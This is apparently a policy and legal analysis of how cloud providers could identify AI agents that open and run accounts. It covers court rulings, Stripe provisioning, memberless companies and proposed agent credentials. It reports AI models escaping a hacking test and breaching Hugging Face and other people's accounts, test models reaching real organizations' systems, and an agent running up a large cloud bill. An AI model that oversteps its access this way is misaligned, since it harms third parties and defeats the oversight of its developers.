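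The appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4. The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They called the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the user's browser made every request and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. They added that courts must resolve real doubts about a criminal statute against liability, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Amazon sought a rehearing, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

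By the same reasoning, the Lisbon company would be the party that enters its cloud account, whatever software it uses. But the ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win and what "access" means in the two anti-hacking laws. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a tort claim for damages, and whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining entry.

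Those different facts may be common in cloud computing. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the result depended on the user's own device making the contact, and that an agent that communicates directly with another company's servers might be treated differently. An agent that manages a cloud account often runs on its developer's servers and sends requests to the provider from there. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), suggests that a developer that does enough to help its users' agents could, at some undefined point, become the legally relevant actor itself. The file on the Lisbon company would not name that developer, although the company presumably could.

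The court did leave website owners a strong tool in their terms of service. Amazon's conditions already cover customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. A cloud provider could adopt a similar clause that makes account holders responsible for any agent they allow to use their accounts. This would require no new regulation, as long as the provider knew who each account holder was.

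### Opening an account through Stripe

The arrangement between Cloudflare and Stripe is the best working example of this approach, because a signed-in human is responsible for the account while an agent does nearly all the work of opening it. Its protocol consists of discovery, authorization and payment.

During discovery, the agent chooses from a catalog of entries that providers publish in a machine-readable format. Cloudflare says the user does not need to know beforehand which company offers what. The Lisbon founders might ask for a booking site and not learn that they are about to become Cloudflare's customers until the terms appear.

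In the authorization step, Stripe vouches for the identity of the signed-in user. Users who already have a Cloudflare account grant access to it through OAuth, a common standard for letting one service act on an account held with another. Requiring a human to accept Cloudflare's terms removes most of the doubt about whether a program can agree to a contract, but that person may be a junior employee with no power to bind the company, in which case the ordinary rules of agency still apply.

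Stripe's payment token hides the card number from both Cloudflare and the agent. The default cap of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so in Stripe's example a user with three providers could spend $300 in total. Stripe's catalog has more than 60 providers, and an agent that used 60 of them could spend $6,000 a month without exceeding any default limit. The cap protects the user from a large bill at any one provider, but it does not help identify the user.

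The human can finish their part before the agent starts. Stripe advises users who want to avoid interruptions to sign in, link their provider accounts and add a payment method beforehand. A linked account remains authorized until the user unlinks it.

What Cloudflare learns about the human depends on what Stripe knows and how much of it Stripe passes on. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for platforms that want to offer the service to their own users, partly describes what Stripe knows. Depending on the country and type of customer, Stripe may require the account owner's legal name, date of birth and a one-time passcode sent by email. The guide also notes that setting a contact email address does not by itself establish the owner's identity. The table compares what Stripe may require with the main items in the 2024 proposal.

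| Item in the 2024 proposal | What Cloudflare receives, as it describes the protocol | What Stripe may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Name | No legal name mentioned | The account owner's legal name |
| Address | None mentioned | The country, and perhaps more |
| Beneficial owners | None mentioned | Possibly, if it has checked the company for other services |
| Payment | A token it can charge | The payment method behind the token |
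| Email and telephone | The email address used with Stripe | An email address confirmed by passcode |
| Internet addresses | Whatever Cloudflare logs itself | Whatever Stripe logs itself |

Cloudflare may collect more than it describes, but on this evidence the attestation alone would not meet the proposal's standard. It could support a reasonable belief about who the customer is, but could not replace a missing address or list of owners.

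The attestation may also identify the wrong customer. If an employee signs in with a personal Stripe account, Stripe can correctly vouch for the employee without naming the Lisbon company that wanted the site and will run it. An investigator could probably still reach the company by asking the employee. Stripe's guide also lets some platforms authenticate their own users without a separate Stripe login, although Stripe's identity requirements still apply. Cloudflare would then depend on Stripe, and Stripe would depend partly on the platform.

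None of this is a reason to reject the approach. A company that already takes payments through Stripe will generally have passed fuller checks, because Stripe is legally required to know the businesses whose money it handles. If Stripe shared the company's verified name, address and owners, Cloudflare could have a better customer record than most sign-up forms produce, and the agent would still finish the job in minutes.

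### The bank behind the card

Payment details are a second way to identify who is responsible for an account. Even if the account is registered under a false name, somebody has to pay for it, and a card or bank account usually leads to a customer whose identity a bank has already checked.

Much of the 2024 cloud proposal's design comes from the US bank rule on customer identification. Before opening an account, a bank must collect a customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It must then verify enough of this, within a reasonable time, to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, compared with two years in the cloud proposal. The bank rule also sets out when a bank can rely on another financial institution's checks, which the cloud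 proposal leaves open. The other institution must be subject to anti-money-laundering rules and a federal regulator, and must certify each year by contract that it carries out the checks.

To trace the Lisbon company, an investigator would start with Cloudflare's token, ask Stripe which card it represents, and then ask the bank that issued the card for the customer's name. Each request may need its own legal process. The bank is likely to be in Portugal, where European rules govern its checks and a US investigator would normally need help from local authorities. This problem would be common, since the 2024 proposal is about foreign customers and most of them presumably bank at home. Getting a name through two companies and a foreign bank is also slow, and one aim of the 2021 order was to have names ready before a hacker could move on.

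The payment trail sometimes ends at the wrong party. A stolen card leads to its owner, and a gift card bought in a shop may lead to nobody. If a platform hands out virtual cards to its users' agents, the bank's customer may be the platform rather than the user. Free accounts have no payment trail, and servers bought with cryptocurrency may not lead to a bank. Even an ordinary company card identifies only the company, because the bank does not usually know whether an employee or a program is spending the money. Card networks have begun developing ways for agents to identify themselves when they pay.

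Bank identity checks may become stricter. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on May 19, gave the Treasury 90 days to propose tougher due diligence. The changes should let banks reasonably identify the "nominal and beneficial owners of accounts", meaning both the person named on an account and its real owner. This would help an investigator whose trail led to a front company. The order only required the Treasury and the bank regulators to "consider" changes to customer identification programs within 180 days, taking into account the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates. Debevoise's *Executive Order Targets Potential Risks of “Non-Work-Authorized Populations”* (2026) gives that deadline as November 16.

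It is unclear whether any rule has followed. The National Consumer Law Center knew of no due-diligence proposal when it wrote *Federal Attack Immigrant Banking and Credit* around July, before the first deadline. The second task could end without a published proposal, because regulators can consider changes and decide against them. The Treasury's proposal on anti-money-laundering programs came out 39 days before the order, as Perkins Coie notes, so it is not a response to the order.

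The order mainly concerns immigrants without permission to work and the people who employ them. It does not mention software that uses accounts. Stricter checks could make the name linked to a card more reliable, but they would not show who or what was using the card.

### Where a name falls short

Naming the responsible organization satisfies only the first sense of "recognize". It does not show that software operates the account, or whether humans still direct that software.

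Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is good evidence that the difference matters in practice. Amazon had accounts for the customers who used the Assistant, with their delivery addresses and payment details, but it still wanted to know when an agent was shopping for them. The district judge found that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, including staff time on tools to detect and block it. Amazon's motives may have been partly commercial, as it sells its own AI agents, and a cloud provider has less reason to keep agents out. But a provider might still want to know whether an agent is operating an account, for example to decide how quickly to cut off an account with unusual activity.

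Defenders of the view could reply that a provider, because it knows its customers, can require them in its terms to disclose any agent and can close the accounts of those who don't. This is a reasonable answer for honest customers, but it gives up part of the original claim. The provider would be recording that software operates the account, which a name was supposed to make unnecessary.

The view works less well for the third sense. Suppose that a year after the booking site opens, when nobody in Lisbon reads the agent's reports any more, the agent starts scanning other companies' networks for weaknesses. The provider's file is accurate, and within a few days an investigator reaches one of the founders, who had forgotten the account existed. The name is still useful, because the founder can shut the agent down and hand over its instructions. But an agent can do a lot of damage in those few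 days, and the provider could not have learned from the file that nobody was in charge.

The orchestrator already has some of the missing information. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents send 70 percent of the requests for certain resources through Stripe's command-line tool, so Stripe can apparently tell many agents from people. Stripe's guide also tells platforms to get fresh approval from an authorized user before an agent's plan creates or changes a service, and to store who approved it and when. These records would be much better evidence of human direction than a passport, at least for the steps that need approval. But Cloudflare does not describe receiving them, and the 2024 proposal would not require Cloudflare to ask for them or the platform to keep them.

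## The view that identity checks miss who runs the account

A cloud provider can have an accurate file on a customer and still not know who or what runs the account. Supporters of this view accept that a name gives an investigator somewhere to start, but they doubt that it reliably leads to the operator, because the file mostly describes who owns the account. An agent may control the company that holds the account, staff may hand the account to an agent after the provider finishes its checks, or the operator may be an intruder unknown to the account holder.

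### Companies that an agent controls

In the 2024 proposal, the U.S. Department of Commerce defined a beneficial owner as an individual, so an agent that controls a company would never be listed as one. The assumption that beneficial owners are human is also common in rules against money laundering. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) traces it to the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards. Those standards allow for companies that own other companies, but they are based on the assumption that every chain of ownership ends with a human.

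The presumption is true for most companies. The provider would list both founders of the Lisbon company even if they let an agent make every decision. The file would omit the agent but include two people who could stop it.

The list of beneficial owners gets shorter as ownership spreads. The Delaware company with five equal Portuguese owners probably has only one beneficial owner, its American manager. If an AI agent takes over the manager's job, the list may be empty. Commerce could argue that one of the five has substantial control, for example because that owner can replace the agent. The argument would be weaker if the company's internal rules required all five to agree before anyone interfered with the agent.

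### Bayern's company without members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an American company can do without human owners altogether. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners are called members. They can arrange its management almost as they please in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

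1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder resigns as a member.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court. Its agreement binds it to follow the software, and it has no member who could change the agreement. The software does not have to be advanced. One of Bayern's examples is a simple online broker of cloud computing.

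The fourth step is the controversial one, because an LLC without members normally dissolves. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) argues that founders can change this rule. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, unless its operating agreement alters or removes that default. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement provides.

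Bayern also describes two ways to get much the same result without a memberless company. In one, the founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then resigns from both. An investigator tracing the ownership would go from one company to the other and back without reaching a human.

In the other, the company keeps its human members but they have no real power. Bayern imagines 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a token sum, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder pays 20 of them to vote no every time, no change can pass. With equal shares, each member would own 0.1 percent of the company, far too little to count as a beneficial owner.

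### What Bayern's critics reply

Bayern's main opponent on the law is Matthew Scherer. According to Bayern, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies largely on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer also takes the statutes' references to members and managers as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in charge. On this view, courts would reject a company run only by software as an absurd result.

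Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section of the same statute provides for LLCs that have lost all their members. Virginia lets an LLC begin without any members, and lawyers use such provisions to create "shelf" companies for later sale. To the charge of absurdity, Bayern responds by asking who would sue, and for what. If a company run by a robot bought a house for $350,000 and the neighbors found out months later, a court could hardly return the house to a seller who had already been paid.

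Bayern seems to have the better argument about the wording of the statutes, but his prediction about the courts is less certain. A judge may distinguish a shelf company, which is waiting for an owner, from Bayern's company, which is designed never to have one again, especially if the company has hurt somebody and nobody is left to answer for it. The dispute matters less to a cloud provider than to a court. Operating agreements are private, so a provider would normally see only that the state had registered the company, and could serve it for years before any judge decided whether it should exist.

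LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's reading and is alarmed by it. LoPucki argues that companies controlled only by algorithms would do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. A ban in one country would achieve little if companies could move elsewhere, and six of the eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed let companies both enter and leave.

LoPucki suggests that requiring every company to disclose its human beneficial owners is the most likely way to detect such companies. A company run by software would then have to admit it or falsely name a human. Lying would be risky because investigators report that front men usually confess when the police confront them. But disclosure works only if somebody checks the answers. Delaware requires most annual corporate reports to name at least one director, yet LoPucki filed one online that named none,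 for a corporation that had none, and the state accepted the payment. A later federal requirement to report beneficial owners no longer covers domestic companies.

Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, found that several states had since changed their business law to accommodate businesses run entirely by computer code. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said that regulators would find it very hard to prevent memberless companies even if they wanted to.

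None of this is evidence that such companies are common. Bayern also mentions an easier way to hide an agent behind a company, which is to give a false name for a member.

### When there are no owners to check

The exemption for US persons depends on "whether a potential customer and all beneficial owners are U.S. persons", which produces an odd result when a company has no beneficial owners.

If a founder in Portugal set up a New York LLC by Bayern's method and then resigned, the company would be a US person because it would exist under US law. It would have no members and, if nobody else controlled it, no beneficial owners. In ordinary logic, a statement about everyone in an empty group is true because there can be no counterexample, so all of the company's beneficial owners would be US persons. Read literally, the proposal would exempt the account.

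The Delaware company with five Portuguese owners would also pass if an agent ran it and no single owner had substantial control, because none of the five would count as a beneficial owner. If they had formed their company in Portugal, it would be a foreign customer and the provider would have to identify it. The exemption would also undo LoPucki's method of detection, which was meant to force companies to admit that no human controlled them. Under the literal reading, a US company that admitted this would escape the rule.

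Commerce would probably reject the literal reading. Its best argument is that a provider with an empty list has not finished looking. Somebody wrote the operating agreement and chose the software. If that person can still change the software or turn it off, they arguably exercise substantial control over the company, even though they are no longer a member.

Several clauses support this answer. Providers must use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person, and their procedures must give them "a sound basis" for verification. They must also plan for cases in which they cannot form a reasonable belief about who a customer or beneficial owner is. The plan should state when to refuse, restrict or close an account. A regulator could fairly expect a provider to use these procedures for a company that left the owners' field blank. The rule's stated purpose also supports the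 answer, because it covers accounts "in which foreign persons have an interest", and a founder abroad may still profit from the company.

This reasoning works well against a founder who has secretly kept control, but less well against one who has really given it up. The clause on failed verification covers an owner whose identity the provider cannot establish, but does not clearly cover a company with no owner. A provider would also find it hard to tell a hidden owner from no owner, because no standard document proves that nobody owns a company. The provider could ask for the operating agreement, but the company might change it the next day.

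### One account over a year

Companies without humans may never become common. Handing work to an agent is much more ordinary and needs no unusual legal structure, so it may be the larger gap in identity checks.

Suppose this time that an engineer at the Lisbon company opens the account by hand in January. The provider does everything the 2024 proposal would require, and its file is complete and correct. Over the following months, the staff hand over more and more of the work. The table shows which records would change.

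| Month | What happens | What changes in the customer file | What changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The engineer opens the account and runs it | The provider creates the file | The company's card starts to show charges |
| March | An agent takes over purchasing, and the engineer approves each order | New internet addresses appear in the access log | The engineer issues an access key for the agent |
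| June | The agent takes over the budget and decides what to buy | A new card number, if the agent gets its own card | The bank's records and the company's spending limits |
| September | The agent takes over administration, including keys, permissions and contact details | A new email address and telephone number, if the provider updates its file | The permission settings inside the account |
| December | The engineer leaves, and nobody reads the agent's reports | Nothing | The company's payroll |

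In March, the engineer still decides what the account does, and the agent mostly saves the engineer typing. By June, the agent makes most of the daily decisions, so the account is agent-operated. In September, the agent also gains control over who else can use the account, because it can issue and cancel keys. After December, no human directs the agent.

None of these steps would trigger the duty to notify the provider, because the owners stay the same all year. The steps do leave traces, but each has an ordinary explanation. Companies replace cards, staff work from new places, and shared inboxes often take over from personal ones. An investigator who already suspected an agent could reconstruct the year from these records, but a provider looking through thousands of files would have little reason to suspect anything.

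The agent may even answer the proposal's periodic check itself. If the provider writes the following January, its message goes to the contact address on file, which the agent now handles. The agent can look up the company's registration and truthfully confirm every detail.

Companies were handing their accounts to outsiders long before AI agents existed. If the Lisbon company had hired a contractor in Porto to manage its servers, the customer file would not have shown that either. This objection is serious because it suggests that the gap comes from the design of customer files and has little to do with AI. The two cases differ once an investigator calls the founders. They could refer the investigator to the contractor, who has a name, a contract and staff who remember what they did. With an agent, the founders may be the last people the investigator can question, and they may know very little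 about the account.

The file would also still be useful to the founders if the agent had cancelled their logins and they wanted the account back, because the provider could use it to confirm who they were.

The example also shows why a simple duty to report a handover would be hard to write. Nobody at the company decided to put an agent in charge of the account. The staff made three smaller decisions, each sensible, and then somebody left. Bayern similarly argues that courts could not draw a clear line between "autonomous" firms and "nearly autonomous" ones. A rule for cloud accounts would have to date the handover to March, June or September, and honest customers would disagree about which was right.

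### Accounts that strangers use

In the Lisbon example, the account holder at least chose the agent. Sometimes the holder and the operator have no connection at all.

Account theft posed this problem well before AI agents did. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that Amazon Web Services (AWS) billed a three-person agency $14,000 for a single day after attackers obtained the agency's access keys. Amazon could not have identified the attackers from its customer records on the agency, however detailed they were.

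Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the AI platform's infrastructure. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For several days, nobody outside the company that built the agents knew whose they were. Hugging Face could recognize the intruder as software but could not name a responsible party, whereas a customer file usually names a responsible party without showing whether software runs the account.

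Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of its models' hacking skills. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that the intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI connected it to its own testing only on the weekend of July 18, when staff found evidence in system logs. OpenAI had far better records of the agents than any cloud provider could have, but still took at least five days after the intrusion ended to make the connection.

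The agents had also used accounts that belonged to other people. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had entered four accounts on four services during the incident, using publicly exposed credentials. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the contents of the other two. Accurate customer records for any of these accounts would have named its holder, who had presumably never dealt with OpenAI's test. An investigator tracing the relayed traffic would have reached the holder of the relay account first.

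OpenAI has not named the four services, so it is unclear whether any of them rented out servers in the sense of the 2024 proposal. Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI work, does rent out computing. Nolan reports that Modal denies any breach of its own platform and that the agents used capacity belonging to one of its customers. Modal's records would therefore have led to that customer.

Those who think a name is enough could answer that finding an innocent account holder still helps, because the holder can close the account and share its records. The access log that the 2024 proposal would require for foreign customers might also show the address a stranger connected from. This answer is reasonable for a single stolen account, but weaker if the address belongs to another stolen account, since the investigator must then start again with a second provider and another innocent customer.

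A developer can also take much longer to notice what its agents have done. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. In one of them, the model had registered an account with a software index by itself, so it was both the applicant and the account's operator.

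### The DN42 bill

Two months before the OpenAI incident, an agent ran up a large cloud bill, and the account did lead back to its owner. Lan Tian (2026) describes the events first-hand in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practice the technology behind the internet. On May 9, a user called JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators for help joining. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user, JertLinc, wanted an index of the network, and said JertLinc had provided an AWS key that would expire the following week.

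The agent used the key to set up servers for the task. Its user shut it down after about 24 hours, and the AWS bill came to $6,531.30. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, adds that the user complained about the card charges and that an emailed request for donations then went to the DN42 mailing list.

Here the payment trail led to the person responsible, as defenders of naming would expect. The agent had a key from its own user, who paid the charges by card and could stop the agent, so nobody needed a subpoena. But the user learned of the spending from the bill, which was slow to arrive. According to Wiggers, practitioners warn that cloud billing lags roughly a day behind what an agent can spend. A correct name in Amazon's files would not have made the user check any sooner.

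The case is weaker evidence on whether anyone could recognize the agent as an agent. DN42's members had only the message's claim that an agent wrote it. One of them thought the message did not read like an agent's writing and suspected a scam. Kelly also cautions that the original records are not openly available, so the story depends on Lan Tian's account and what the user chose to say.

The OpenAI incident shows that a correct file on the account holder does not always lead to the party behind the operator, and the DN42 case shows that an agent-operated account can be traced. Neither incident shows how often tracing succeeds. Measuring that would require counting the accounts that agents run and finding out how many have a holder who is also the agent's principal.

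The known cases are also a poor sample. The DN42 agent announced itself. Hugging Face uses AI in its defenses, which IST thinks may have made the intrusion easier to detect. Similar intrusions elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's models were being tested with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the incident is a poor guide to how an ordinary customer's agent behaves.

If the AWS sign-up form had asked about AI agents, JertLinc could have declared the agent. The same question would not have revealed the OpenAI models that entered four accounts, because the account holders did not know about the models.

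## The view that agents should carry their own credentials

Supporters of "know your agent" rules think a provider should check an agent's credential alongside the customer's identity before it lets the agent open or run an account. An agent credential is a verifiable digital statement of what an agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do. If the provider only asked on a sign-up form whether an AI agent was filling it in, it would have to take the applicant's word for the answer. Gordon (2026), in *Know your agent*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of the payments group Ant's enterprise arm, who asked at a conference in Macau: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

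### What a credential would add

Under the 2024 proposal, the customer file would not show whether the Lisbon company had authorized the agent that filled in the form. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for organizations. In a discussion paper on payments by agents, GLEIF (2026) argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility, but that a practical way to demonstrate delegated authority is missing. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion because it would supply part of such a system, but it is right that one is needed.

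Credentials would also distinguish an agent's actions from those of the people it works for. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, two specialists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology write that people commonly let agents use their passwords, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. They argue that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates it.

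The engineer in Lisbon who gave the agent an access key in March could have given it such a credential instead. The provider could then tell the agent's commands from the engineer's in its logs, and the company could cut off either one's access without affecting the other's. If the provider enforced the credential's limits, staff would have had to sign a broader one when they gave the agent more power in June and again in September. The provider would then have a dated record of the handover, which otherwise left only scattered traces.

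The approach could even suit Cloudflare's temporary accounts, because an agent could attach a credential to the command that puts a website online, and no human would have to fill in a form.

### An identifier for every running agent

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent with its own user and history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. A user account does not distinguish between two agents working for the same user, and an access key for one service does not help track an agent across services.

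The proposed ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the AI system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any other information that might help somebody decide how to treat the agent, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of agents that created it or that it created.

The links between an agent and its sub-agents matter because an agent can divide a task among them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates sub-agents on several companies' systems and has them make scam calls. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that leads back to the original agent, and investigators follow the links to the user. This tracing would work much the same way if the sub-agents rented servers.

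An ID is only useful if it withstands three kinds of attack:

- tampering, in which somebody alters the ID on its way to the recipient;
- ID spoofing, in which somebody forges an ID and attributes it to a trusted author;
- instance spoofing, in which somebody attaches a genuine ID to a different agent.

Encrypted connections protect against tampering, and digital signatures protect against forgery. Preventing instance spoofing requires a technical link between the ID and the agent's output. The paper suggests adapting existing standards that tie statements about origin to digital content. The recipient must also trust whoever wrote the ID, a problem the paper sets aside.

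*IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, in settings where an agent can have a large effect on the world, such as large financial transactions and contact with humans. Its examples do not include cloud accounts, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to them because an agent with a rented server can reach many other computers.

### Somebody who can answer for the agent

An identifier is of little use to an investigator unless it leads to a person or organization. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines IDs with identity binding and certification. Identity binding means authenticating a person or organization and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a license plate links a car to a driver. Certification means that someone vouches for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it is allowed.

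Binding does not require a public name, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for good reason, as internet providers do when the police ask about a subscriber. The paper also describes a hypothetical company in which agents do most of the work. At least one human can answer for each agent, and the company's counterparties, or a mediator, can find out who that is.

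The 2024 proposal asks for nothing of the kind, so the engineer who supervises the Lisbon company's agent would not appear in the file.

### Three signed tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how a user could give an agent limited, provable authority by extending login technology that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 handles the permission, as OAuth does when a user links an existing Cloudflare account through Stripe. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who the user is from an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that has logged the user in.

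In the proposed scheme, the user logs in with an OpenID provider, registers the agent there and authorizes it. This produces three tokens, or signed pieces of data:

- The user's ID token identifies the human, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, authorizes this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example through a hash (a short digital fingerprint), so that nobody can transfer the permission to another agent. It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

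A service that checks all three can confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has allowed the action.

Stating the limits is the hardest part. A founder might write "build the booking site and don't spend too much", which two AI models could interpret differently. South and colleagues conclude that plain language is too imprecise to enforce on its own. They propose having a model translate the instruction into a formal list of resources the agent may use, which the user then approves. Ordinary software can enforce the list even if somebody has tricked the agent. The approach works better for resources than for tasks, because a cloud provider can easily stop an agent from starting a third server but would struggle to confirm that the first two are running a booking site.

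### One delegation chain at sign-up

The token scheme starts from a human user, but a cloud provider mostly needs to know about a company. For this purpose GLEIF has developed the verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI), a digitally signed form of the code that identifies an organization in financial dealings. Hood (2026), in a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would use vLEIs to build a chain of authorization from a company through its human officers to its agent. Combined with a delegation token, the chain could work like this for the Lisbon company:

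1. An issuer in GLEIF's system confirms that the company exists and gives it a signed credential.
2. The company gives one of the founders a role credential, which shows that the founder may sign for it.
3. The founder signs a credential for the agent. It allows the agent to open one hosting account, run up to two servers and spend up to $50 a month until March 31. It also includes an address where a provider can check whether the company has revoked it.
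4. The agent presents all three credentials at sign-up. To prove that the last one is its own, it uses a private key that only it should control to sign a random number from the provider.
5. The provider checks the signatures, scope, expiry and revocation status.
6. The provider opens the account in the company's name and gives the agent access within the limits.

The provider checks the signatures in reverse order. It uses the founder's public key to confirm that the founder signed the agent's credential, the company's key to confirm the founder's role, and the issuer's key to confirm the company's identity. The issuer's authority traces back to GLEIF, whose key the provider already trusts. If anyone had changed a single character, a check would fail. The checks would not show whether the founder had read the terms before signing them.

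Scope and expiry are simpler to check, because the provider only has to compare the agent's request with the credential's list of permissions and expiry date. To check for revocation, the provider needs an up-to-date answer from the address in the credential. A provider that relied on yesterday's answer might admit an agent whose credential the company revoked this morning.

The spending limit has a loophole. If the agent showed the same credential to ten hosting companies, each would see a valid limit of $50, and together they could charge $500 a month. Stripe's default cap has the same weakness. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks each action against the organization's current record of who may do what, and reserves part of the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. This would close the loophole, but the record would have to be available whenever the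 agent acted.

A chain through a human officer would also be awkward for Bayern's company without members, because it would still need a human to sign for its agent. The founder could get around this by paying somebody to act as an officer, and an investigator would then at least have a person to question.

### Published standards and drafts

Several components of this chain already exist as standards. OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect are in everyday use. Identity Week reports that the International Organization for Standardization has extended ISO 17442, its standard for legal entity identifiers, to cover vLEIs, including how issuers grant and revoke them. But vLEIs identify organizations and their representatives, and their use with agents is mostly still a proposal. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026), by GLEIF's chief executive, argues for using them this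 way. A test with the Bank for International Settlements used vLEIs to exchange financial data, but Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes the system as a prototype.

The parts specific to agents are less mature. The most advanced draft at the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. The draft treats an agent as a "workload", a running program to which cloud systems can already assign an identity. It requires every agent to have a unique identifier and credentials that are tied to a cryptographic key and expire, preferably soon. The AI model itself must never have access to the credentials, since hidden instructions in a web page might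 cause it to reveal them. The draft calls static access keys, the kind that JertLinc gave the DN42 agent, an "antipattern".

An IETF working group adopted the text from Kasselman and colleagues and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the subject, and the draft is not yet a standard. Many other drafts have not been adopted by any group, including *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that pass their authority on to other agents. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the IETF's OAuth group alone. The count suggests that interest is strong and that nobody knows yet which format will be widely adopted.

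The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has also moved from research to drafts. In October 2025 it published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025). The paper's lead author also led the work on delegation tokens. In June 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that a working group had approved two drafts related to agents. One covers what a system should do when an action needs somebody's approval first.

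NIST's work matters most for a future cloud rule because NIST, like the Bureau of Industry and Security, belongs to the Commerce Department. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. Its questions covered how to identify and authorize agents, and how to keep records that nobody can later deny. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the government now writes "SI", for super intelligence), still described a potential project and invited comments on its scope. NIST has not yet issued guidelines that Commerce could simply cite in a rule.

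The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that responses to a separate NIST request on the security of agents showed wide support for unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Several supporters, such as Okta, sell identity or security services, so their agreement is better evidence that the technology is feasible than that customers need it. Respondents also treated NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as a foundation that does not yet fully cover agents.

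### Know your agent in payments

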